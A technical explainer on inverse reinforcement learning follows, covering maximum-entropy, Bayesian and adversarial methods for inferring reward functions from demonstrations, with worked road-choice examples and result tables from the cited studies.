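$$H(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{a}\pi_t(a\mid s_t)\log\frac{1}{\pi_t(a\mid s_t)}\Big],$$

where $T$ is the length of the task and the policy may change over time. It measures the randomness of each action given what the driver knows when she takes it. Randomness in the environment, such as traffic lights, does not count.

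### From multipliers to reward weights

The analyst wants to solve

$$\max_\pi \; H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu(\pi) = \hat\mu.$$

The usual way to handle such constraints is to give each one a Lagrange multiplier, a price on violating it. There is one constraint for each feature, so the multipliers form a vector $\theta$ with one entry per feature:

$$\Lambda(\pi,\theta) = H(\pi) + \theta^\top\left(\mu(\pi) - \hat\mu\right).$$

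For a fixed $\theta$, the term $\theta^\top\hat\mu$ doesn't depend on the policy. The rest is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left(\theta^\top\phi(s_t,a_t) - \log\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)\right)\right],$$

which is the expected total of a reward $\theta^\top\phi$ plus a bonus for unpredictable choices. The multipliers, which started as prices on mismatched features, are now the weights of a reward function.

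The analyst finds the best policy for this $\theta$ by working backwards. At the last step, the analyst chooses probabilities that sum to 1 and maximise $\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left[\theta^\top\phi(s,a) - \log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$. At the maximum, $\theta^\top\phi(s,a) - \log\pi(a\mid s)$ is the same for every action, so $\pi(a\mid s)$ is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\phi(s,a))$ and the maximum is $\log\sum_a\exp(\theta^\top\phi(s,a))$. One step earlier, the analyst adds the discounted expected value of the next state's maximum to $\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$ and repeats the calculation. Continuing to the first step gives the soft Bellman equations from earlier, with their policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \exp(Q_\theta(s,a) - V_\theta(s))$.

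In the three-road example, the slow road is half as likely as either fast road. Ten extra minutes therefore halve a road's probability, so the weight on a minute is $-\ln 2/10$, or about −0.069.

### The same weights from maximum likelihood

It remains to find the $\theta$ for which the policy matches the demonstrator's features. Substituting $\pi_\theta$ into the Lagrangian gives the dual function,

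$$g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[V_\theta(s_0)\right] - \theta^\top\hat\mu,$$

where the average is over starting states, and the right multipliers minimise it.

Now suppose the analyst had never heard of entropy, but assumed softmax choice and maximised the likelihood of the recorded actions. The log probability of an action is $Q_\theta(s,a) - V_\theta(s)$. Discounting each term and adding them up along a trajectory gives

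$$\sum_t \gamma^t\left[\theta^\top\phi(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_\theta(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\right] - V_\theta(s_t)\right].$$

Averaged over many trips, the value of each next state cancels against the same value one step later, and only the first remains. The average log-likelihood is then

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \theta^\top\hat\mu - \mathbb{E}\left[V_\theta(s_0)\right] = -g(\theta),$$

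up to a constant. Maximising the likelihood and minimising the dual are the same problem, with the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \hat\mu - \mu(\pi_\theta).$$

In words, the gradient is the demonstrated minus the predicted feature expectations. When it is zero, the features match.

In a random environment, the values cancel exactly only if the recorded transitions occur at their true frequencies, so the two estimates can differ when there are few trips. This log-likelihood also gives later actions less weight when $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the eleventh action counts about a third as much as the first, whereas an ordinary likelihood counts them equally.

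### The algorithm

Each round has three steps:

1. **Backward pass.** Starting from the last time step, compute $Q_\theta$, $V_\theta$ and the policy $\pi_\theta$ for the current weights.
2. **Forward pass.** Starting from the first time step, compute the probability $d_t(s)$ of being in each state at each time, using $d_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} d_t(s)\,\pi_{\theta,t}(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$. Then add up the features, $\mu(\pi_\theta) = \sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{s,a} d_t(s)\,\pi_{\theta,t}(a\mid s)\,\phi(s,a)$.
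3. **Weight update.** Replace $\theta$ with $\theta + \alpha\left(\hat\mu - \mu(\pi_\theta)\right)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.

The first two steps are the inner loop. They avoid listing every possible route, of which there are exponentially many.

With three roads and a starting weight of zero, the model gives each road a third of the trips and predicts an average of 28.3 minutes. The driver's average is 27, so the gradient is −1.33. A step size of 0.03 moves the weight to −0.04. The model now predicts 27.5 minutes, so the next step moves the weight to −0.055. Later steps bring it close to −0.069.

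The dual is convex when the reward is linear in its weights. For any one policy, $\Lambda$ is linear in $\theta$, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. Gradient descent therefore can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Gleave and Toyer note that the original problem is not convex in general when its variables are the separate action probabilities. The chance of reaching a state depends on products of these probabilities, so the feature constraints are nonlinear. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey restore convexity by using the probabilities of whole action sequences as the variables. The likelihood of a small record in a random environment may still not be concave, because the leftover value terms don't cancel.

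A convex problem can still have many solutions, as when one feature is net climb, or its best weights may be infinite, as for a traveller who never takes the slow road. Requiring only an approximate match makes both problems manageable. Allowing each feature a margin of error adds an L1 penalty to the dual, and each margin sets the strength of the penalty on that feature's weight. According to the 2008 paper, the bound on the sampling error grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

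Because its expected features match the demonstrator's, the softmax policy has the same value as the demonstrator's policy under any reward that is linear in the features. This guarantee doesn't cover a planner that always takes the best action under the inferred reward, because its feature expectations differ. Such a planner can still do well in some cases. In a helicopter simulator, Ziebart and colleagues added noise to an optimal hovering controller and recorded five demonstrations of 100 steps. A controller optimised for their inferred reward did at least as well as these demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. They state that quadratic costs, like those in this test, guarantee such a result. Maximum margin planning did badly on the same data, because no cost function has an optimal trajectory with the demonstrated features.

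### A safe payment or a gamble

The 2008 version of the method defined probabilities over whole trajectories. In a deterministic environment, it makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward:

$$P_\theta(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\exp\left(\sum_t \theta^\top\phi(s_t,a_t)\right).$$

Without discounting, the causal version gives exactly the same probabilities, with $Z(\theta) = \exp V_\theta(s_0)$. For random environments, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the exponential by the trajectory's transition probabilities. They presented this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour.

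A small example shows what happens when randomness matters. A person can take a safe action that pays 1, or a gamble that pays 2 or −2 with equal chance. The gamble is worth 0 on average. Weighting trajectories by their exponentiated reward gives

$$P(\text{gamble}) = \frac{\tfrac12 e^{2} + \tfrac12 e^{-2}}{e^{1} + \tfrac12 e^{2} + \tfrac12 e^{-2}} \approx \frac{3.76}{6.48} \approx 0.58.$$

The causal version averages the payoffs before it takes the exponential:

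$$P(\text{gamble}) = \frac{e^{0}}{e^{1} + e^{0}} \approx 0.27.$$

The trajectory version predicts that she prefers the gamble, even though it is worse on average. It gives a probability of 57% to gambling and winning and only 1% to gambling and losing, which is impossible with a fair coin. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey explain that the model lets the agent choose the next state, with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. She can therefore choose to win with a penalty of $\log 2$, or 0.69, which still leaves her better off than not gambling.

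Larger stakes make the error worse. If all the payoffs triple, the trajectory version predicts the gamble 91% of the time and the causal version 5%. If only the loss changes, from −2 to −100, the causal probability falls to almost zero, but the trajectory version still gives 58%, because the losing outcome contributed almost nothing to its sum even at −2. Gleave and Toyer give a similar example, in which a shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state with a reward of −100.

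This also distorts the inferred reward. Suppose the analyst sees someone gamble on 27% of occasions and assumes that the gambler's reward is $\theta$ times the payoff. The causal version fits this rate with $\theta = 1$. The trajectory version can't fit it, because it predicts a rate of at least 47% for every value of $\theta$.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey compared the two versions on a simulated chase in which three agents move around a four-by-four grid and their moves sometimes fail. In six settings with different preferences and success rates, the causal version consistently predicted the agents' actions better. The simulated agents chose optimal actions for a time horizon that varied at random and did not follow either model, so the test did not favour the causal version by design. However, each agent's behaviour depended on the others' unknown policies, which made the problem non-convex,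 so the learning procedure could settle on a suboptimal solution.

### Predicting the routes of taxi drivers

A road network is close to deterministic, since a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left, so the trajectory version is safe to use there. Ziebart and colleagues tested it in their 2008 paper on GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded over 12 weeks and covering more than 3,000 hours and 100,000 miles. They matched the data to a map with over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible transitions between them, and divided the data into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too circular, and trained on a fifth of the rest, which left 7,403 for testing.

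The reward had 22 features, which counted the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed level and with each number of lanes, and the turns of each kind, from straight on to hard left. The destination changed from trip to trip, but all trips shared one set of weights. To save time and limit circular routes, the training compared each recorded route with a fixed set of reasonably good routes rather than every possible one.

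Each model predicted the route of a test trip from its origin and destination. The baselines were the fastest route, maximum margin planning, and softmax choice over ordinary action values. The softmax baseline appears twice in the table, first with its most likely route and then with the highest-reward route under its learned weights.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched | Average log probability |
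|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Softmax over ordinary action values | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Cheapest route under the same weights | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The most likely route under the model overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.79% of the distance on an average trip. By the stricter measure, the model matched almost all of the driver's route on just over half of the trips.

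Ziebart and colleagues report that maximum entropy was significantly better than the other models on every measure. But it beat the lowest-cost-route baseline by only about one percentage point of distance, while that baseline beat the fastest route by more than five. Learning the drivers' preferences therefore mattered much more than the choice between the two softmax models.

The difference in log probability looks more impressive, since maximum entropy made a typical recorded route almost three times as probable as its rival did, but it is harder to interpret. The text describes these routes as training routes, while the table's caption describes them as withheld. If the model also calculated its probabilities over the fixed set of good routes, some of its advantage may have come from leaving bad routes out.

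The learned weights were plausible too. For example, they penalized each additional road segment as much as 1.4 extra seconds of driving, so the model avoided routes made up of many short roads.

Because the model gives probabilities, it can also guess where a driver is going. Let $V_g(s)$ be the soft value of state $s$ for a driver with destination $g$. If she has driven from A to B, Bayes' theorem gives

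$$P(g \mid \text{route so far}) \propto \exp\left(V_g(B) - V_g(A)\right)P(g).$$

Suppose an eastern and a western office are equally likely destinations, and both have a soft value of −10 at the start. After a few minutes, the western office's value is −8 and the eastern office's is −12. The probability that the driver is heading to the western office is then $e^2/(e^2+e^{-2})$, or 98%. Ziebart and colleagues tested this on five destinations in the city. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), used the same approach to predict a driver's next turn, route and destination. A navigation system could use such predictions to warn drivers of traffic jams ahead without asking where they are going.

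### The economists' model

In dynamic discrete choice, the economists' version of IRL, the randomness comes from the hidden reward terms described earlier. Each action $a$ has a shock $\varepsilon(a)$, and the driver always takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$. For example, if she has to drop off a parcel on the slow road, the shock for taking that road is higher.

Type I extreme value shocks lead to softmax choice, and Rawat and Rust explain where the entropy comes from. If the shocks are independent, with mean zero and scale 1, the average shock of action $a$ on the occasions when the driver takes it is $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. A rarely chosen action needs a large shock to win. Averaging over all her choices gives

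$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left[-\log\pi(a\mid s)\right],$$

which is exactly the entropy of her policy. What looks like a taste for randomness in one model is the average of her unseen rewards in the other. The traveller who takes the fast road 80% of the time has an average shock of 0.22 on her fast trips and 1.61 on her slow ones, or 0.50 overall.

Economists usually fit this model with Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm. Its outer loop searches for the reward parameters that maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices, and its inner loop solves the soft Bellman equations for each candidate set of parameters. Sanghvi and colleagues prove that for linear rewards this approach is equivalent to maximum-causal-entropy IRL, with the same policy and gradient. Their proof is for undiscounted problems, but they say that simple modifications extend it to discounted ones.

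The usual implementations differ. Economists typically solve the inner problem with Newton's method, which needs few iterations, although each takes on the order of $|S|^3$ operations. They can also include the transition probabilities in the likelihood and estimate them from the same data, whereas the maximum-entropy derivation takes them as given.

The two fields also explain the randomness differently. Gleave and Toyer say that the entropy bonus lets the algorithm treat a demonstrator's suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Rawat and Rust object that it is unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of her own policy. They mention one possible justification, from Matejka and McKay, in which entropy represents the effort of learning about the options, but it covers only a single decision.

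The explanation makes no difference to predictions as long as the model stays the same, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to help the driver. Suppose the fast road has a reward of $\ln 4$, about 1.39, and the slow road 0, and a navigation system makes a driver who takes the fast road 80% of the time take it every time. If her slow trips were mistakes, her average reward rises from 1.11 to 1.39. If she had good reasons for them, her average reward was already 1.61, shocks included, and the system lowers it to 1.39.

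The economists' account assumes that each day's shock is independent of the previous day's, which is false if the parcels come every Friday. It also assumes that the shocks follow an extreme value distribution. Rawat and Rust describe both assumptions as restrictive and say that economists adopted them largely because they make the computation manageable.

### Neural-network rewards

A weighted sum of features can't represent a driver who dislikes hills only when the road is icy, unless the analyst adds that combination as a feature. Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner therefore replace the weighted sum with a neural network in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015). They point out that an algorithm can learn a separate reward for every state in small problems, but many realistic problems need a function that generalises.

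The likelihood derivation still works for any differentiable reward $r_\theta(s,a)$. By the chain rule, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{s,a}\left[\hat\rho(s,a) - \rho_{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\right]\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a),$$

where $\hat\rho$ is the demonstrator's estimated occupancy measure. If she takes an exit more often than the model predicts, the update pushes the reward of that exit up. The algorithm runs the backward and forward passes as before, then sends the differences in occupancy through the network by backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks.

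When the reward is a neural network, the problem is no longer convex, so the result can depend on the network's starting weights. Gleave and Toyer explain that the maximum-entropy argument no longer applies either, because there are no fixed features to match, but that the method seems to work well in practice. They report that it has learned rewards in gridworlds from pixel observations.

More flexible rewards usually need more demonstrations. Sanghvi and colleagues found that maximum-causal-entropy IRL did well with few trajectories on a grid where three features marked paths, obstacles and the goal. What the algorithm learned from seeing the demonstrator avoid one obstacle applied to all of them. In another task, where a car has to climb out of a valley, they gave each of 10,000 states its own feature, and the method needed about 400 trajectories to do well. Matching features then means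 matching how often the demonstrator visited each state, so what the algorithm learns about one state doesn't carry over to similar states.

### The cost of the inner loop

Each weight update requires solving the soft Bellman equations again and running another forward pass. Sanghvi and colleagues measured the total training time on square grids containing objects of four colours.

| Grid | States | Training time |
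|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 | 256 | 32 seconds |
| 32 by 32 | 1,024 | 472 seconds |
| 64 by 64 | 4,096 | 10,699 seconds |

Each fourfold increase in the number of states multiplied the training time by 15 to 23. Training on the largest grid took nearly three hours, while an estimator from economics that does not re-solve the problem at each update took 104 seconds.

The inner loop is also hard to run when the states are camera images or a robot's joint angles, because there are too many states to list. The exact algorithm needs transition probabilities as well, and for many physical tasks nobody has a good model of them. Guided cost learning avoids both requirements by estimating the predicted half of the gradient from sampled trajectories. It relies on the trajectory version of the model, so it is well justified only when the outcomes of actions are nearly certain.

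## Bayesian inference over reward functions

The methods described so far return a single reward function, even when many others explain the demonstrations almost as well. They select one using a margin, an entropy argument or a penalty on large weights. Bayesian IRL instead assigns a probability to every reward function, so the result shows the uncertainty when the demonstrations are ambiguous. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the approach.

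### From prior to posterior

The analyst starts with a prior $p(r)$, a distribution that describes how plausible each reward is before he has seen any trips. He also needs a likelihood, the probability of the recorded actions under each reward. Ramachandran and Amir use softmax choice over ordinary action values, and they read $\beta$ as the analyst's confidence that the demonstrator picks good actions. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior,

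$$p(r \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; p(r)\prod_{i} \frac{\exp\left(\beta Q^*_r(s_i,a_i)\right)}{\sum_b \exp\left(\beta Q^*_r(s_i,b)\right)}.$$

Take the traveller who chose the fast road on eight of ten trips. With $\beta = 1$ and a standard normal prior on $\theta$, the posterior is proportional to $e^{-\theta^2/2}\,e^{8\theta}/(1+e^\theta)^{10}$. Its peak lies where

$$8 - \frac{10}{1+e^{-\theta}} - \theta = 0,$$

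which gives $\theta \approx 0.90$. The likelihood alone gave 1.39, and the prior pulls the estimate towards zero.

The width of the posterior measures uncertainty, which a point estimate leaves out. About 95% of the probability lies between −0.2 and 2.1, and there is a 5% chance that she actually prefers the slow road. If she had taken the fast road on 8,000 of 10,000 trips, the peak would be at 1.39 and the 95% interval would run only from 1.34 to 1.43.

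For the 1-euro toll, the likelihood estimate forecasts 60% fast trips whether it is based on ten observed trips or 10,000. With ten trips, the posterior gives an average forecast of 49% and a 95% interval from 24% to 76%. With 10,000 trips, the interval is 58% to 61%. A council could reasonably act on the forecast from 10,000 trips, but wait for more data if it had only ten.

### Choosing a prior

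Ramachandran and Amir let the reward depend only on the state and suggest several priors. An analyst who knows only the range of the rewards can use a uniform prior. If the analyst expects most states to have negligible rewards, a Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero is better. For a task with a goal, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range, because a few states should have high rewards and the rest low ones.

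These priors treat each state separately, but the rewards of different states are often related. In an adventure game, picking up the treasure is worth about the same whether or not some door is locked. Ramachandran and Amir represented this with an Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, in which states that differ in one detail tend to have related rewards. On simulated dungeon games, their method recovered the rewards significantly better with this prior than with the uniform and Gaussian priors.

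### A loss plus a regulariser

Taking the negative logarithm of the posterior gives

$$-\log p(r \mid \mathcal{D}) = -\sum_i \log \pi_r(a_i \mid s_i) \;-\; \log p(r) \;+\; \text{constant}.$$

The first term is the likelihood loss and the second is a regulariser. A normal prior gives a penalty on squared rewards, and a Laplace prior gives an L1 penalty. The standard normal prior in the traveller example contributes $\theta^2/2$, or $0.05\theta^2$ per trip over ten trips. This is the penalty that earlier kept the estimate finite when all ten trips used the fast road.

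The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the reward at the peak of the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's linear programme returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior, provided the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extends the idea to other methods by replacing the softmax likelihood with $\exp(\beta f(\mathcal{D}, r))$, where $f$ measures how well a reward fits the data.

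| Earlier method | What $f$ measures | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, from trajectories | Demonstrator's value minus the best possible value | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss | The same gap, plain or squared | Gaussian |
| MWAL | Learner's lead over the demonstrator on its worst feature | Uniform |
| Policy matching | Minus the squared policy error | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy | Log probability of the trajectories | Uniform |

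Only the maximum-entropy row uses the actual probability of the recorded behaviour. In the other rows, the peak of the posterior matches the earlier method's result, but the posterior's width has no clear meaning.

### The mean or the peak

For applications that need a single reward function, Ramachandran and Amir recommend the posterior mean, because when a posterior has several peaks, the highest one represents it poorly. They also prove that planning with the mean reward gives the policy with the highest expected value over the posterior. The same reasoning applies to the centroid of the feasible set.

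Choi and Kim argue for using the posterior's peak, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, rather than its mean. In their example, five states form a chain with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. One action moves right with probability 60% and left otherwise, and the other returns to the left end. The demonstrator always tries to move right, which is optimal. Under the mean reward, it is optimal to stay at the left end once there, while the MAP reward leads to the correct policy in every state. The prior's peak was at the true rewards, which helps the MAP estimate, but the MAP estimate also gave the correct policy with a uniform prior.

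They found the same pattern on a 24-by-24 grid with 36 reward weights. With the same likelihood and prior, the policy for the posterior mean lost 2.21 units of value and the policy for the MAP estimate lost 0.16. With 144 weights the losses were much closer, at 0.54 and 0.45. These results are consistent with the theorem because it assumes a correct likelihood, which these tests didn't have. The softmax likelihood allows for mistakes, but the demonstrators made none, so the posterior mean gives weight to rewards under which the demonstrator often acted badly.

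### Walking through the rewards

There is usually no formula for the posterior, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It moves around a grid of possible reward vectors:

1. Start at a random reward vector and compute its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward vector at random, and compute the action values of the current policy under it.
3. If some action now beats the one that the policy takes, solve the MDP again, starting from the old policy.
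4. Move to the new reward with probability $\min(1, p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}})$, where each $p$ is the prior times the likelihood. Otherwise stay. Return to step 2.

In the long run, the walk visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using demonstrators that were good but not optimal. The inferred rewards were closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies were better.

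They also prove that the walk converges quickly, with the number of steps growing as the square of the number of states $N$. The proof needs a uniform prior and rewards no larger than a constant divided by $N$. They call this limit harmless because the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards, but it does seem to matter. With 1,000 states, a limit of 1/1,000 and $\gamma = 0.9$, no action value exceeds 0.01, so a softmax demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ chooses almost at random. Raising $\beta$ to compensate invalidates the proof's bound.

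### Sampling action values instead

PolicyWalk may have to solve a planning problem at every step, and it can need a million steps because neighbouring samples are so similar. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the planning by working backwards. Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes a set of optimal action values and reads off the reward that would produce them:

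$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_b Q(s',b).$$

Computing the posterior density takes one pass of arithmetic. The action values give the likelihood, the reward gives the prior, and a correction factor accounts for the change of variables. Replacing the maximum with a softmax makes the calculation smooth, so the sampler can use the gradient to take long steps that are rarely rejected.

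The table gives the seconds needed per effective sample, which adjusts for the similarity between successive samples.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, gradients make PolicyWalk about 13 times faster, and avoiding the planning problem gives a further 24-fold speedup. ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems, taking between 2 and 19 hours on three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart.

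### Fitting an approximate posterior

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The analyst chooses a family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. AVRIL, a variational method that Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar published in 2021, took 1 to 5 minutes on the same control tasks. However, it learns a distribution over rewards but only a single estimate of the action values. Tying the rewards to that estimate makes their distribution much too narrow.

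*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) fits a distribution over the action values themselves. Its method, QVIRL, uses a neural network to give each action value a mean, a standard deviation, and a short list of numbers that determines how strongly it correlates with the others. The correlations matter because choices reveal only differences between action values. An analyst who doesn't know how much a driver wants to reach the office may be unsure of the value of each of two roads by 10 units, but still be sure that one road is better by 1. A model without correlations would treat the driver's choice between them as nearly unpredictable.

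The Bellman equation turns the distribution over action values into one over rewards. Since the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, QVIRL takes the maximum two variables at a time and replaces each result with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. A second approximation gives the average softmax probability. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \log p(a \mid s) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(r)\,\|\,p(r)\right),$$

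where $q(r)$ is the fitted distribution over rewards and $p(a \mid s)$ is the predicted probability of the recorded action, averaged over the uncertain action values. This is again a loss plus a regulariser, but the regulariser now applies to a whole distribution.

Bajgar and colleagues tested the methods on 100 random 8-by-8 grids with five demonstrations of five steps each, using ValueWalk's samples as the reference. The policies in the last column maximise the average reward under each posterior and are scored on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an optimal one.

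| Method | Distance from ValueWalk's posterior | True reward inside the 90% interval | Policy's true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0 | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 0.486 | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 1.704 | 52.1% | −22.2 |

QVIRL's intervals are about as wide as they should be, and AVRIL's are far too narrow. The test made accurate intervals easier to obtain, because the methods used the correct $\beta$ and the prior that had generated most of the rewards. No exact posterior is available for comparison on Atari games, where the input is raw pixels. QVIRL scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of IQ-Learn, a strong method that gives no posterior. Training took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core for the smaller tasks and up to about seven hours on a graphics processor for Atari.

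### Asking for the most informative demonstration

Demonstrations take people's time, and a posterior can help an analyst decide which ones to request. Under an early rule that Manuel Lopes and colleagues proposed in 2009, the analyst requests a demonstration at the state where he is least sure of the demonstrator's action probabilities. Under a rule that Kweon and colleagues proposed in 2023, he requests a whole trajectory from the starting state where the demonstrator's actions are, in total, hardest to predict. But unpredictable choices are not always informative. Suppose he knows that two roads at one junction are equally good for a driver. At another junction, he knows that she strongly prefers one road, but not which. He predicts a 50/50 choice at both, but watching her at the first junction would teach him nothing, while one trip through the second would make him nearly certain which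 road she prefers.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the 2023 rule can get stuck for good. Their grid contains a "jail" that the agent can't leave. Every action there has the same value, so the demonstrator always chooses at random, and the rule keeps asking for demonstrations that start in the jail. They propose choosing the starting state $s_0$ with the largest expected information gain,

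$$H(r \mid \mathcal{D}) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid s_0}\left[H(r \mid \mathcal{D}, \tau)\right],$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the posterior and $\tau$ is the trajectory that the demonstrator would provide. In the jail this is zero.

An analyst who only wants a good policy can be more selective, because once he knows that one road is worse than another, he doesn't need to know by how much. PAC-EIG, another rule from the same paper, therefore targets information about whether each action would beat the learner's current choice by at least $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$. If the learner loses less than this at every step, its total loss stays below $\varepsilon$. Bajgar and colleagues prove bounds on the expected number of demonstrations needed to meet this standard with a chosen probability. They describe this as the first such guarantee for demonstrators who make mistakes, although it assumes a finite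 problem with known transitions and a known $\beta$.

The choice of posterior affects how well these rules work. In the 2026 study, Bajgar and colleagues used the information-gain rule to request up to 30 demonstrations on random grids. The rule did almost as well with QVIRL as with ValueWalk, but with AVRIL it stopped improving after 10 requests. In a simulated moon landing, QVIRL learned substantially faster with either of two query rules than with randomly chosen starting states.

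### Acting cautiously

A posterior also lets a learner avoid actions that would be bad under some plausible rewards. In one QVIRL example, an agent can reach its goal by going through a tile of unknown reward or around it. The agent has seen one demonstration, which is consistent with either route being best. Under the mean reward, going through is worth 8.0 and going around is worth 5.2, so the agent goes through. When it plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, going through is worth 2.7, so it goes around.

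On the 100 random grids, Bajgar and colleagues measured caution by a policy's average return under the worst tenth of the rewards in ValueWalk's posterior. Optimising this measure with ValueWalk raised it from 59.9 to 62.1. With QVIRL it rose only from 49.0 to 49.7, while the average return over the whole posterior fell from 106.4 to 89.6 (averages can exceed 100 because the true reward sets the scale). QVIRL may have lost so much for so little gain because it approximates the extremes of the posterior less well than the mean. The optimal policy under the true reward scored −4.1 on the same measure, since it is not designed to avoid states whose rewards the demonstrations left uncertain.

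### What more trips cannot settle

Some of a posterior's uncertainty can remain however much data is collected. The driver's trips through the junction before the council rebuilt it show only that $e + q = 1$, where $e$ is her extra reward for exit $a$ and $q$ is her extra reward for road X. With independent standard normal priors on $e$ and $q$, the difference $e - q$ still has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.41 after a million trips. Her behaviour at the rebuilt junction depends on this difference, so the 95% interval for her use of exit $a$ there runs from 6% to 94%. The correct figure is 27%.

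A stronger prior narrows the interval without any new evidence from the trips. If the analyst believes that drivers hardly care about exits and gives $e$ a standard deviation of 0.1, he predicts 27%, with an interval from 20% to 36%. If he gives $q$ that standard deviation instead, he predicts 73%, with an interval from 64% to 80%. Both posteriors fit the old trips perfectly, but the second gives a wrong prediction with a narrow interval. Repeating the analysis with a different prior reveals the problem, because only the parts of the answer that the data don't determine can change much. The query rules above can't fix it, since they choose only where a trip starts, not where the exits lead.

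## Adversarial methods and divergence losses

Exact maximum-entropy IRL is impractical for tasks such as teaching a robot arm to pour almonds from one cup into another. Adversarial methods instead compare the demonstrations with the behaviour of a learner acting in the environment. They alternate between changing the reward to better distinguish the two and changing the learner's policy to make its behaviour more like the demonstrations.

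### Estimating the partition function from samples

If $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory, the loss for the trajectory version of the maximum-entropy model is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N R_\theta(\tau_i) + \log Z(\theta), \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_\tau \exp R_\theta(\tau).$$

The first term needs only the demonstrations. The difficulty is $Z(\theta)$, the partition function, which adds up every possible trajectory. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate it from $M$ trajectories sampled from a policy $q$:

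$$Z(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau_j)}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

Dividing by $q(\tau_j)$ corrects for how often the policy produces each trajectory, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose the fast road has a reward of $\ln 4$ and the slow road 0, so $Z = 4 + 1 = 5$. If the policy takes each road half the time, the samples are $4/0.5 = 8$ and $1/0.5 = 2$, which average 5. If it takes the fast road on only 1% of trips, the long-run average is still 5, but 37% of batches of 100 trips contain no fast trip and give an estimate of 1.01. If it takes the fast road on 80% of trips, every sample is exactly 5.

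The best sampling policy is therefore the softmax policy for the current reward, which is what the inner loop used to compute. Guided cost learning approaches it gradually:

1. Run the current policy and add the new trajectories to the pool of samples.
2. Update the reward, raising it on the demonstrations and lowering it on the samples, weighted by $\exp R_\theta(\tau_j)/q(\tau_j)$.
3. Improve the policy a little under the new reward plus an entropy bonus, and return to step 1.

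Step 2 needs no transition probabilities, because the robot generates the trajectories itself. With small batches, Finn and colleagues had to add the demonstrations to the samples, because otherwise the algorithm can raise the reward of the demonstrations indefinitely without raising its estimate of $Z$.

The researchers tested the method on a PR2 robot, which had to place a plate in a dish rack and pour almonds into a cup. People guided the arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. Their hand-written reward for the dish rack task made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. The table compares the method's success rates with those of an earlier sample-based method.

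| Method | Dish rack | Pouring |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy IRL | 0% | 10% |
| Guided cost learning, policy trained alongside the reward | 100% | 84.7% |
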